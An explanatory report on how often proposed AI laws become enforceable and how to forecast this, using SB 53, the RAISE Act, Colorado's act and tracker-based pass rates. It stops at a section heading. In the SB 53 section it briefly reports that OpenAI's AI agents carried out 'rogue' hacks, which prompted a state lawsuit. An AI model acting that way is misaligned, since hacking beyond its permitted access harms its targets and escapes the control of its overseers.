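# How often proposed AI laws become enforceable, and how to forecast it

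## What it means for a bill to become enforceable law

A bill is a proposed law that a legislature has yet to adopt. Legislators file far more bills than they pass. US state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a running count by MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for its clients. The count is broad, including both bills that set up study committees and bills that would make developers manage catastrophic risks.

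Anyone predicting whether governments will constrain AI companies needs to consider both whether a bill will be enacted and whether it contains a *binding duty*, meaning a legal requirement on those who develop or deploy AI that carries a consequence for breach. Such a duty becomes *enforceable law* once a legislature has enacted it, its start date has arrived, somebody has the power to enforce it, and no court order or higher law blocks it. Bills fail at each of these points, some of them years after a governor signs them.

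### One bill, from filing to enforcement

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became enforceable law. It is a *frontier safety bill*, meaning that it places safety duties on developers of the most capable general AI models. The legislature had passed a more demanding bill from its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047.

Filing a bill takes a legislator little effort. Each California member may introduce 35 bills per two-year session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Wiener filed SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and rewrote it on February 27. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) says the February version mostly protected whistleblowers at AI labs and included none of the reporting or auditing duties that safety advocates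 had wanted.

A new bill goes to one or more committees, small groups of members who hold hearings on it, amend it and decide whether the full chamber should consider it. Most bills get no further. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, assembled about a million state bills and found that, on average across the states, 41% reached the floor, where the full chamber debates and votes. SB 53 first passed two Senate committees 13 to 0. The Appropriations Committee then put it on the "suspense file", a holding list for bills that would cost the state money, and released it a month later.

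Members usually debate and amend a bill on the floor at its second reading and take the final vote at its third. The Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law* describes this sequence for that state. The California Senate passed SB 53 on May 28 by 37 votes to 0.

The second chamber then repeats the process and may change the text. The Assembly stage changed what SB 53 was about. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced amendments in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that would make the largest AI companies disclose how they handle safety. The amendments followed the advice of a working group that Newsom had convened. The Senate's unanimous vote in May had therefore been on a much smaller bill. Over the next two months, Wiener and the Assembly cut back the enlarged version to meet opponents' concerns. By September, according to the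 California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill no longer required independent audits from 2030, the top penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the heaviest duties applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million. The Assembly passed that text 59 to 7 on September 12. Because it differed from what the Senate had approved, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed 29 to 8.

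The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the 1,200 bills the legislature passed in 2024 (CalMatters, 2025), and legislators rarely override a veto, which requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

Most of the act took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report certain safety incidents to the state. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

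In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 with a new model release, which the company disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Such an allegation leads to a penalty only if the Attorney General takes it up. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over hacks that its AI agents had carried out during the summer. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of building and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing state investigations. The suit does not automatically count as SB 53's first enforcement action, because two months earlier *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported that the act did not reach the OpenAI hack. The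 act's definitions suggest why. Most categories of reportable incident require death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophe, which the act defines as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

An enforceable duty can still fail to cover the event that people had in mind when they asked for it. SB 53's practical reach also depends on choices that California is still making. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists several, including which companies the policy should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

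### Two other routes

In the European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose a law. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each work out their own amendments, and negotiators then settle a common text that both must adopt. The law's duties often begin to apply in stages over several years, as those of the EU's AI Act do. Individual legislators can't file EU proposals as they can state bills, so an EU proposal has already been through a screening that a state bill has not. Forecasters are usually less unsure about whether an EU proposal will pass than about when it will pass and which provisions will remain.

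In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, a bill's chances depend heavily on whether the government sponsors it. The government normally has a majority in the lower house and controls most of its timetable, so ministers' bills get debating time and usually pass, while most backbenchers' bills run out of time. A forecaster should ask early on whether the government has introduced a bill or only promised one, and whether an election could come before the bill is finished, because pending bills lapse when Parliament is dissolved.

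### Four events that share a headline

News reports use "passes AI law" for several different events, only one of which is enactment. SB 53 "passed" on May 28, when one chamber approved it, on September 13, when the legislature gave it final approval, and on September 29, when it was enacted as law.

Forecasting whether a bill will become law is separate from forecasting whether the enacted text *keeps its duty*. In mid-July 2025, someone could have forecast that SB 53 would become law, that it would make large developers publish a safety framework, and that it would require independent audits. The first two forecasts would have been right and the third wrong. In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes, called "chapter amendments", with legislative leaders after both chambers have voted. The legislature approved the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill, in June 2025. Governor Kathy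 Hochul signed it on December 19 with significant changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and signed the final version only on March 27, 2026. The long wait was lawful because the state constitution gives the governor a fixed number of days once a bill arrives but sets no deadline for lawmakers to send it, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains.

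A duty that survives into the enacted text may still never take effect. Colorado enacted a broad AI Act covering "high-risk" systems in 2024, then in 2025 postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement on May 14, 2026, so the original act will never apply to anyone, Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. A tracker that records enactments would count the 2024 act as a success, although a count of duties in force would exclude it.

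Finally, a duty may be unenforceable even after its start date because a court has blocked it or federal law has overridden it (*preemption*). Companies often sue before the start date. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued in federal court to stop California from enforcing a training-data disclosure law due to begin in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company is also challenging Colorado's AI law, and the case could delay the replacement law past its planned start on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Preemption was still mostly a threat in mid-2026. Six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were doing so more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*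 (2026).

### Base rates and reference classes

A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which an event happened, and it serves as a starting probability. For example, Washington State legislators introduced about 1,630 bills a year over ten years and passed about 320 a year, according to the legislature's own figures. Someone who knows only that a member has filed a bill there should start at 320 ÷ 1,630, or about 20%, and adjust that estimate as they learn more.

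A *reference class* is the set of cases a forecaster treats as comparable, and choosing it can matter more than any later step. In data collected by Eidelman and colleagues, fewer than 15% of bills reached the floor in New Jersey and Massachusetts, while 75% did in Colorado and Arkansas. The 41% average across states would mislead a forecaster in any of the four. That average gives every state equal weight; pooling all the bills yields 36% (360,000 of about a million).

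Estimates of how often bills become law also depend on which measures are counted. MultiState puts the average share of state bills that become law below 15%, while Eidelman and colleagues put the share of state legislation enacted above 30%. Part of the gap may come from resolutions, which express a chamber's view or handle its business and seldom change the law. Eidelman's dataset included 275,000 resolutions, about three-quarters of which reached the floor. A forecaster who used the higher figure as the rate for a contested regulatory bill could start with an estimate at least double the right one.

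A reference class narrowed to fit a bill exactly contains few cases, and they may be a skewed selection. In California and New York, three prominent frontier safety bills reached a governor in 2024 and 2025 (SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act), and two became law. That is some guide to what governors do with such bills, but it is useless as a starting probability for a newly filed bill because the set leaves out every bill that died in committee.

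### Multiplying the steps

The four events form a chain, since each can happen only if the one before it has. The probability of reaching the end is a product:

P(enforceable) = P(enacted) × P(keeps its duty | enacted) × P(takes effect | keeps its duty) × P(not blocked | takes effect)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(keeps its duty | enacted) is the share of enacted bills that still contain the duty. The calculation leaves out bills that failed.

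This example applies the formula to invented numbers. A bill has a 10% chance of enactment. If enacted, it has a 70% chance of keeping its duty. A duty that survives has an 80% chance of taking effect, and one in effect has a 90% chance of not being blocked. The bill's chance of becoming enforceable law is then 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0504, or about 5%. Each step after enactment is likely to succeed, but together they halve the estimate. Out of 1,000 such bills, legislatures would enact 100, of which 70 would keep the duty, 56 would see it take effect, and about 50 would end as enforceable law.

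The result also changes as the early factors become known. Once a governor has signed a text that contains the duty, the first two factors become 1, so the result with the invented figures is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Colorado's 2024 act was signed with the duty in its text, but it still failed.

The factors for a particular bill tend to move in opposite directions, because sponsors win votes by removing duties. The cuts to SB 53 in the summer of 2025 removed the audits and probably raised the bill's chance of enactment. A forecaster who raises the first factor after a friendly amendment should also recheck the second. The formula also assumes that the bill already contains the duty. In May 2025 SB 53 contained no duty to publish a safety framework, so forecasting one required a separate estimate of the chance that a later amendment would add it.

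### Wording a question that can resolve

A usable forecasting question specifies a jurisdiction, a date, a required duty and a way to check the result. "Will New York regulate frontier AI?" cannot be scored because people who agree on every fact could still disagree about the answer. A usable version is "On March 1, 2027, will New York State law require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for their frontier models, with a civil penalty for failing to do so?" The answer could count as yes if the state's published statutes contain that requirement with a start date on or before March 1, and specify the penalty and an official who can pursue it. There would also have to be no court order or federal law in force that day that prevents the state from enforcing the requirement against such developers generally.

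The March deadline matters because the RAISE Act's duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). A question about enforceable law that closed on December 31, 2026 would resolve no, while one about enactment would resolve yes. Because of the word "generally", the March question would still resolve yes if a judge shielded a single company that sued. It would resolve no if legislators postponed the start past March.

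Asking about a duty instead of a specific bill also sometimes changes the answer. In early 2024, a forecaster would have been right to predict that SB 1047 would not become law, and also that California would enact safety duties for frontier developers by the end of 2025, through a bill that did not yet exist.

Whether anyone will use the power to enforce a law needs a separate test. For SB 53, a sound test would be whether the Attorney General has filed a complaint that seeks penalties under section 22757.15. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI has the right plaintiff and a plausible defendant, but whoever resolves the question would still have to check whether the complaint seeks penalties under that section.

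## Finding the pass rate for AI bills in US states

US states enacted about 12% of the AI-related bills filed in 2025, according to the largest published count. That is a reasonable base rate for an AI bill. Other counts for that year give rates from 5% to 20%, mostly because their compilers use different definitions of an AI bill and of when a bill has become law.

### What each tracker counts

MultiState has the largest count. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a tally from November 2025, reports 136 laws out of 1,136 bills for 2025 and 99 out of 635 for 2024. It gives the 2025 share as 10%, but 136 ÷ 1,136 is 12%. The final 2025 figures, in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, are 144 laws out of 1,208 bills. Some MultiState pages differ by one (145 laws for 2025, 634 bills for 2024), which changes either year's rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

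Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked a narrower set of bills in *The State of State AI*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that works on data and AI policy. Of 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, they counted 20 as enacted. By late October, the Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, had found 73 laws in 27 states, out of nearly 600 bills.

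The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) publishes yearly lists of AI bills that give each bill's final status. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States* (Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn) counts 888 bills in the lists for 2019 to 2024 and finds that legislatures approved 142 of them.

Two university centers publish totals for AI laws but no matching totals for bills. The NYU Center on Technology Policy counted 159 laws for 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*), and Stanford HAI counted 150 (*AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

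| Source | Period | What it includes | Bills filed | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2024 | Anything touching AI, including task forces, budget items, deepfakes, facial recognition and driverless cars | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| MultiState | 2025, to November 21 | Same | 1,136 | 136 | 12.0% |
| MultiState | 2025, full year | Same | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Gluck and colleagues (FPF) | 2025, to early autumn | Bills that could affect private AI developers and users | 210 | 20, of which governors had signed 11 | 9.5% |
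| Transparency Coalition | 2025, to late October | AI-related bills | Nearly 600 | 73 | Just over 12% |
| Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn (NCSL lists) | 2019–2024 | AI bills and resolutions | 888 | 142, of which 15 "adopted" | 16.0% |
| Brennen (NYU) | 2025 | AI laws, with data center laws kept separate | No total | 159 | None |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | Laws whose final text contains "artificial intelligence" | No total | 150 | None |

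NCSL's list for 2025 has 1,033 bills. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives rougher figures for that year of more than 1,000 bills and roughly 100 laws, a pass rate of about 10%.

Filling the gaps in the table by dividing one tracker's laws by another's bills can give a badly wrong pass rate. For 2023, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 49 state laws. NCSL's list for that year has 132 bills, while *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID), has 328 bills whose main subject is AI. Dividing Stanford's laws by NCSL's bills gives 37%, and dividing them by Denver's gives 15%. Neither figure is a pass rate, because some of the 49 laws may be missing from either list of bills.

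Loose wording causes a similar problem. CAID's announcement refers to 3,502 "AI laws" that NCSL has confirmed. These must be bills, because the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* pools the NCSL and MultiState lists and analyzes only 276 enacted measures for 2023 to 2025.

### Why the counts disagree

MultiState's list is broad because it combines the bills that many clients have asked the firm to watch. FPF leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal statutes, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce training and public education, reasoning that these seldom put obligations on AI companies. Stanford searches for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would not count a law about "synthetic media" that never uses that phrase.

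Depending on which of these rules a source uses, the same state can look active or inactive on AI legislation. Stanford HAI counts no AI laws in Rhode Island from 2016 to 2025, but Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn put it among the states that had approved more AI measures than average by the end of 2024. The Transparency Coalition counts 27 states that enacted an AI law in 2025 (to late October), while Jamison and Palacios Figueroa count 38 and NYU counts 46.

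Counts of AI bills differ even within a narrower subject. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites an NCSL figure of 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, but when Gluck and colleagues sorted NCSL's list, they found 295 that would put an obligation on industry. For chatbots, the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, reported 22 bills in 22 states by March 20, 2026. A few months later, Engine, which lobbies for startups, reported close to 100 in 34 states (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). New filings probably explain little of that difference, because most legislators file early in the year.

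Deepfake bills affect the overall pass rate more than any other category. They accounted for 67 of the 144 laws MultiState counted in 2025. If they made up less than 47% of the 1,208 bills filed, or about 560, then the remaining bills passed less than 12% of the time. Suppose legislators filed 250 deepfake bills that year, a guess informed by the 188 that the Free State Foundation reported for early 2026. The other 77 laws would then have come from 958 bills, a rate of 8%. A forecaster who applies MultiState's 12% to a bill on another subject, such as hiring software, is relying partly on the success of deepfake bills.

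Budget items inflate the rate as well. Legislatures have to pass a budget, so an AI clause inside one is far more likely to pass than the same clause in its own bill. New York's 2025 law on AI companions was part of the state budget. In the NCSL lists for 2019 to 2024, 22 of the 142 approved measures (15%) dealt with appropriations, compared with 3% of all the AI bills on NCSL's 2025 list. The comparison is loose because the years don't match, but the difference is large.

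Resolutions affect the pass rate less for AI measures than for state legislation in general. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn separate 127 measures that states "enacted" from 15 that they "adopted", the usual word for passing a resolution. Excluding the 15 from the successes lowers the rate from 16.0% to 14.3%. The rate for bills alone would be slightly higher, because the 888 measures still include resolutions that failed.

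Companion bills lower the pass rate. In New York and several other states, a sponsor in each chamber often files the same proposal, so two bills produce at most one law. MultiState merges New York's pairs in its list of laws but leaves them separate in its list of bills. According to NCSL's figures, New York legislators filed 128 AI measures from 2019 to 2024 and approved 3, or 2.3%. If all 128 belonged to pairs, New York considered 64 proposals and approved 4.7% of them. Counting each of those pairs once would raise the national rate only from 16.0% to 17.2%, so the double count matters little when forecasting a national total, though it is important for a New York bill.

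A one-year pass rate understates a bill's chance of ever passing because it counts bills that carry over to the next year as failures. Most states run two-year sessions that open in odd-numbered years. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills continue from 2025, according to MultiState. New York's S 1169, a bill on discrimination by high-risk AI systems, did not become law in 2025, but the state Senate passed it in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June. The chance that a bill filed in 2025 would ever pass was therefore somewhat above 12%.

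Trackers also assign carried-over bills to years in different ways. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a technology trade association, combines bills carried over from 2024 with new ones from 2025. MultiState's list of 2025 laws includes two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024, because Virginia's session ran across both years.

The date of the count matters most in the middle of a year. By July 1, 2025, states had enacted 121 of the 159 AI laws that NYU counted for that year, or 76%. States had already introduced most of the year's bills by then, so a pass rate calculated in July would have been roughly a quarter too low. By November, the date made almost no difference. MultiState's rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points between its November and final counts, although seven states were still in session at the time of the November count.

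### Five pass rates from one list

Counting a bill as enacted once both chambers pass it, rather than once the governor signs it, nearly doubles the pass rate for FPF's 210 bills. Governors had signed 11 of them (5.2%) when Gluck and colleagues published their report in October 2025. Nine more, in California and New York, had passed both chambers, which brings the total to 20 (9.5%). The report uses this broader count and gives a rate of around 9%.

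Three of those nine apparently failed. CCIA noted that Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots. Two more Californian bills, SB 7 and SB 11, are not on MultiState's November list of new laws that bind private AI developers or deployers. The other five Californian bills are on that list, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. The total is therefore 17 laws, or 8.1%.

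The numerator and denominator also differ in scope, because FPF's 20 laws exclude those that deal only with the government's own use of AI, while its 210 bills include them. Gluck and colleagues class 76% of the 210, or about 160 bills, as placing obligations on industry. Dividing 17 by 160 gives 10.6%.

Counting government-use measures in both the numerator and the denominator raises the rate much more. The report's supplement charts the sponsors' parties for every enacted bill FPF tracked, including those on government use. The sponsors were 59.5% Democratic and 40.5% Republican. A total of 37 bills (split 22 to 15) or 42 bills (25 to 17) would produce those percentages, but 20 bills would not. FPF's list therefore seems to have contained about 40 bills that passed both chambers, for a rate of 18% to 20%.

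For a bill that would regulate companies, 10.6% is the best of these rates because it counts signed laws and compares them with bills of roughly the same kind. But it averages light disclosure rules and heavy ones, and only a small share of AI laws impose any binding duty on companies.

### The trend from 2023 to 2026

State legislators have proposed AI bills at a much faster-growing rate than they have passed them. MultiState counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, while Stanford counted 49, 131 and 150 AI laws in those years. MultiState's figures put the pass rate at 15.6% in 2024 and 11.9% in 2025. Between those two years, its count of bills rose by 573 and its count of laws by 45, or about one additional law for every thirteen additional bills.

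If bills passed or failed independently of each other, chance alone would produce a fall this large about 3% of the time. Companion bills and copies of other states' bills aren't independent, so the true figure is higher, but the fall is probably real. The legislative calendar may explain some of it. In even-numbered years, states that carry bills over from the previous year start with some already partway through the process, whereas 2025 was the first year of most sessions.

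The rate for 2023 is harder to establish. The Institute for Family Studies' pooled list contains 276 laws for 2023 to 2025. Subtracting MultiState's totals of 99 for 2024 and 144 for 2025 leaves 33. If all 33 were from 2023, and legislators filed close to 200 bills that year, the pass rate was about 17%. Some of the 33 may be later laws that only NCSL had listed, so this estimate could easily be too high.

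For 2026, Engine reports more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states. NYU had counted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. NYU publishes a full-year summary each December, so for now the July figure is the best basis for estimating a 2026 total. CCIA (2026) announced its annual review on December 1 and said that nearly every state that held a legislative session had introduced AI legislation, but the announcement gave no totals.

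The July count is missing California, whose governor acts on most bills in September and October. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits and had yet to decide on others. In 2025, states enacted 38 AI laws after July 1. Another 38 in the second half of 2026 would bring the year's total to 147. If the second half instead made up the same share of the year's laws as in 2025, the total would be 143.

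Dividing either total by at least 1,500 bills gives a pass rate of 10% or less. The counts of laws and bills come from different trackers, so the rate itself is not very reliable. But dividing NYU's count of laws by MultiState's count of bills for 2025, which also mixes trackers, gives 13%. The rate therefore fell again in 2026, unless Engine's count uses a much broader definition of an AI bill than MultiState's.

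### Did federal pressure reduce the number of states legislating?

Twenty-nine states had enacted an AI law in 2026 by July 1, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Brennen suggests that federal efforts to override state AI laws, including President Trump's executive order of December 2025, may have limited the number.

The legislative calendar is a simpler explanation for much of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had none in 2026. At least three of them (Texas, Montana and Nevada) enacted AI laws in 2025. Brennen counts 21 states without a 2026 AI law at the start of July, ten of which were still in session. Subtracting those ten and the four that had no session leaves seven states that finished a 2026 session without enacting an AI law. Four states enacted no AI law in 2025, so the difference left to explain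 is much smaller than ten.

Texas alone could account for the fall in the number of laws. Stanford HAI counted 12 AI laws in Texas in 2025, and NYU's mid-year total fell by 12, from 121 to 109. The two centers use different definitions, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the Texas count and the fall are similar in size.

Brennen also looks for signs of pressure in which states did not enact AI laws. If pressure worked through party loyalty, Republican states should have been less likely to enact them. By July, 14 of the 23 states under full Republican control (about 61%) had enacted an AI law, compared with 11 of the 16 under full Democratic control (69%). Without Texas, Montana and North Dakota, the Republican share rises to 14 of 20 (70%), and the partisan gap disappears.

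A second test is whether states with more federal money at stake were less likely to legislate, since the order told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. States that had not legislated by July had an average of $920.9 million in such funds, compared with $742.2 million for states that had, as one would expect if states with more to lose were more cautious. California's new laws narrow the gap, because moving it to the second group changes the averages to $873.7 million for states without a law and $779.6 million for states with one. (Brennen's article swaps those two figures, which would reverse the gap, but only the order given here keeps the national total the same.) Texas, which has the largest broadband allocation of any state, accounts for much of the remaining gap, but it had no legislative session in which to pass a law.

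So there is little evidence that federal pressure stopped states from legislating. It could have had an effect too small to show in these counts, and it could have changed what states chose to pass. Brennen finds that the 2026 laws leaned toward child safety and data centers, two subjects that the order exempted. For forecasting how many AI laws states will enact in 2027, the return of Texas and the three other legislatures that meet only in odd years is a firmer guide than federal pressure.

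### Do AI bills pass less often than other bills?

MultiState puts the average pass rate for all state bills at under 15%. The rate for AI bills was 15.6% in 2024 and 11.9% in 2025. Since the exact average could be anywhere below 15%, even the 2025 rate could equal or exceed it. On this evidence, AI bills as a group pass about as often as other bills.

The older estimate of above 30%, from Eidelman and colleagues, would imply that AI bills pass far less often than bills in general, but resolutions could explain most of the discrepancy. If the 30% applies to that study's bills and resolutions together, about 382,000 measures passed. If all of the roughly 206,000 resolutions that reached the floor were among them, the other 176,000 or so were bills, which is 18% of the study's million bills.

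This reading could be wrong, but the alternative, a 30% pass rate, is hard to believe. Only 36% of that study's bills reached the floor, so about five out of six of those would have had to survive the rest of the process, which for most of them included a second chamber and a governor.

The remaining difference between 15% and 18% could come from how each source weights the states. Pooling every bill in the country gives most influence to the legislatures that file the most, and those tend to pass a small share. Averaging the states' own rates gives a higher figure, because some small legislatures pass nearly everything they take up. Delaware, South Carolina and the two Dakotas approved every AI measure on NCSL's lists from 2019 to 2024. The three states with the most filings look very different:

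| State | AI measures filed, 2019–2024 | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| California | 82 | 8 | 9.8% |
| Illinois | 64 | 9 | 14.1% |
| All others, with the District of Columbia | 614 | 122 | 19.9% |

These figures from Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn also complicate the comparison with bills in general. New York, California and Illinois supplied 31% of all the AI measures. If their share of ordinary bills is smaller than that, AI bills will seem less likely to pass nationally even if each legislature treats them like any other bill. A fair test would compare AI bills with other bills in the same state and session. Washington State passes about 20% of all its bills, the same as the rate for AI measures outside New York, California and Illinois.

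A forecaster assessing a particular bill should start with the state's pass rate and adjust it for the recent decline. MultiState's national rate fell by about a quarter from 2024 to 2025. Applying the same reduction to each state's rate gives a new AI bill roughly a 7% chance in California, 11% in Illinois and 15% in most other states. New York's figure needs more caution because it is based on three approvals, while Stanford HAI counts ten AI laws there in 2025 alone.

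## Adjusting the state rate for what a bill would require

A state bill that would put a duty on AI companies has about an 8% chance of becoming law with a duty still in it. AI bills that put no duty on companies pass nearly twice as often. The general rate of 12% is therefore too high a starting point for most bills that would regulate companies, though bills on some subjects pass much more often than others.

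### Bills that bind companies

By November 2025, MultiState had counted 136 AI laws for the year, which it sorted by whom they bind. Only 26 place a duty on private developers or deployers. Another 65 deal with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them. Nineteen bind only public bodies, such as California's rule that police disclose when AI wrote a report. The remaining 26 contain no mandate, such as a law setting up a Mississippi task force and a Connecticut law allowing tests of driverless cars.

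Only five of the 26 laws that bind companies are broad. Four, including SB 53, cover AI developers generally, and the fifth covers deployers and extends an older Utah act. The other 21 each target a product or a line of business, and ten of those concern health care or therapy.

Calculating a pass rate also requires the number of bills that would have bound companies, which MultiState does not give. Gluck and colleagues found 295 bills with industry obligations on NCSL's list, or 30.1% of those they classified. If the same share held for MultiState's 1,136 bills, about 342 would have bound companies. The 26 laws that bind companies would then represent a pass rate of 7.6%, compared with 13.9% for the other 794 bills, which produced 110 laws.

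This is a rough estimate because it combines two lists and two teams' judgments about what counts as an obligation. MultiState's list includes more marginal subjects than NCSL's, so bills that would bind companies could make up less than 30% of it, and their pass rate could be higher. Dividing the 26 laws directly by the 295 bills gives 8.8%.

FPF's own list, which avoids most of the mixing, gave a rate of 10.6%. Two of its 17 laws hardly belong in the count, because Arkansas's determines who owns AI-generated content and one of Utah's narrows an existing disclosure duty. Without them, the rate is 9.4%. Any rate from 7% to 10% is defensible, and 8% is a fair single estimate.

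The 8% already includes some of the risk that a bill will be weakened before it passes. A bill that became law after losing every duty on companies would count among the bills but not among the 26 laws, if Gluck and colleagues classified it from its earlier text. The 8% therefore covers the first two factors in the chain of probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance that some duty survives would count the risk of losing every duty twice, but the survival of a particular duty, such as an audit, still needs its own estimate.

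### Rates by subject

Gluck and colleagues also publish the share of bills in each category and list the ones that passed. The shares don't work out to whole numbers of bills out of 210, probably because some bills fall into two categories, so the counts below are ranges. The laws counted don't include the three California bills that Newsom vetoed.

| Subject, 2025 | Bills filed | Laws | Approximate rate |
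|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 8–9 | 3 | 35% |
| Frontier or foundation models | 6–7 | 2 | 30% |
| Health care | 18–21 | 5 | 25% |
| Generative AI | 23–26 | 2 | 8% |
| High-risk or automated decisions | 25–28 | 2 | 7–8% |
| Employment | 20–23 | 0 | 0% |

Most of these rows contain too few laws to support firm conclusions. If every bill had an 8% chance of becoming law, 21 employment bills would produce no laws about 17% of the time. The health-care result is harder to attribute to chance, because 20 such bills would produce five or more laws only about 2% of the time.

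Chatbot bills show how quickly a high enactment rate can fall. According to Brennen, legislators had filed more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and enacted 14 by July 1, 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later put the year's chatbot bills at nearly 126, in 37 states. Tobey and colleagues reported that Newsom signed two more in September. That makes 16 laws from 126 bills, or about 13%. The number of laws had multiplied since 2025, but the number of bills had grown much faster as legislators across the country took up the idea.

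Even at 13%, chatbot bills become law more often than most bills that bind companies. Both parties support them. Of the 14 laws, six came from states under full Democratic control and eight from states under full Republican control. These laws can also impose heavy duties. SB 1119, one of California's new laws, requires operators to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. A year earlier, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if certain harms were foreseeable.

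Even a popular bill can fail. Utah's chatbot bill passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

The passage rate for health care bills depends heavily on which bills are counted. FPF's category is narrow and seems to leave out most bills on insurers. NCSL's category covers 13.3% of its 1,033 bills, or about 137. Dividing MultiState's ten health-related laws by those 137 bills gives 7%, far below FPF's 25%, though NCSL's category also includes bills that bind no one in the private sector. Limits on AI in health care probably pass at least as often as other duties on companies, but it is unclear how much more often, if at all.

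States have kept passing narrow AI laws in 2026. Brennen counted at least six new laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, in states as different as Iowa and Washington. Maine restricted AI therapy in April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). These laws typically forbid a specific act, such as letting software alone deny a claim, and don't affect the rest of the AI industry.

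Broad bills against algorithmic discrimination have the worst record. They would require any company that uses AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to guard against biased outcomes. MultiState counted about a dozen broad deployer bills in 2025, and none of the discrimination bills among them became law. That alone proves little, because twelve bills with an 8% chance each would all fail 37% of the time.

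The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In March, the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed 19 active proposals with duties specific to automated decisions, counting companion bills once. By July, Brennen was describing a "near total collapse" of broad discrimination protections. Colorado's 2024 act is the one clear success in three years, and the state legislature has since replaced it. One success against a dozen failures in 2025 and up to 19 in 2026 suggests a success rate near 3%. Some of the 2026 proposals were carried over from 2025, so the number of independent trials is smaller.

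Legislators have responded by writing narrower bills. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) found that bills covering AI across every sector had become even rarer, while bills on particular harms and types of system had multiplied. When a broad bill stalls, a forecaster should check whether narrower bills contain parts of it.

A proposal can also become law through one bill even if another bill containing it fails. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) marks as failed a New York bill requiring advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers, but New York passed such a law in 2025 through another bill.

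### The sponsor's party

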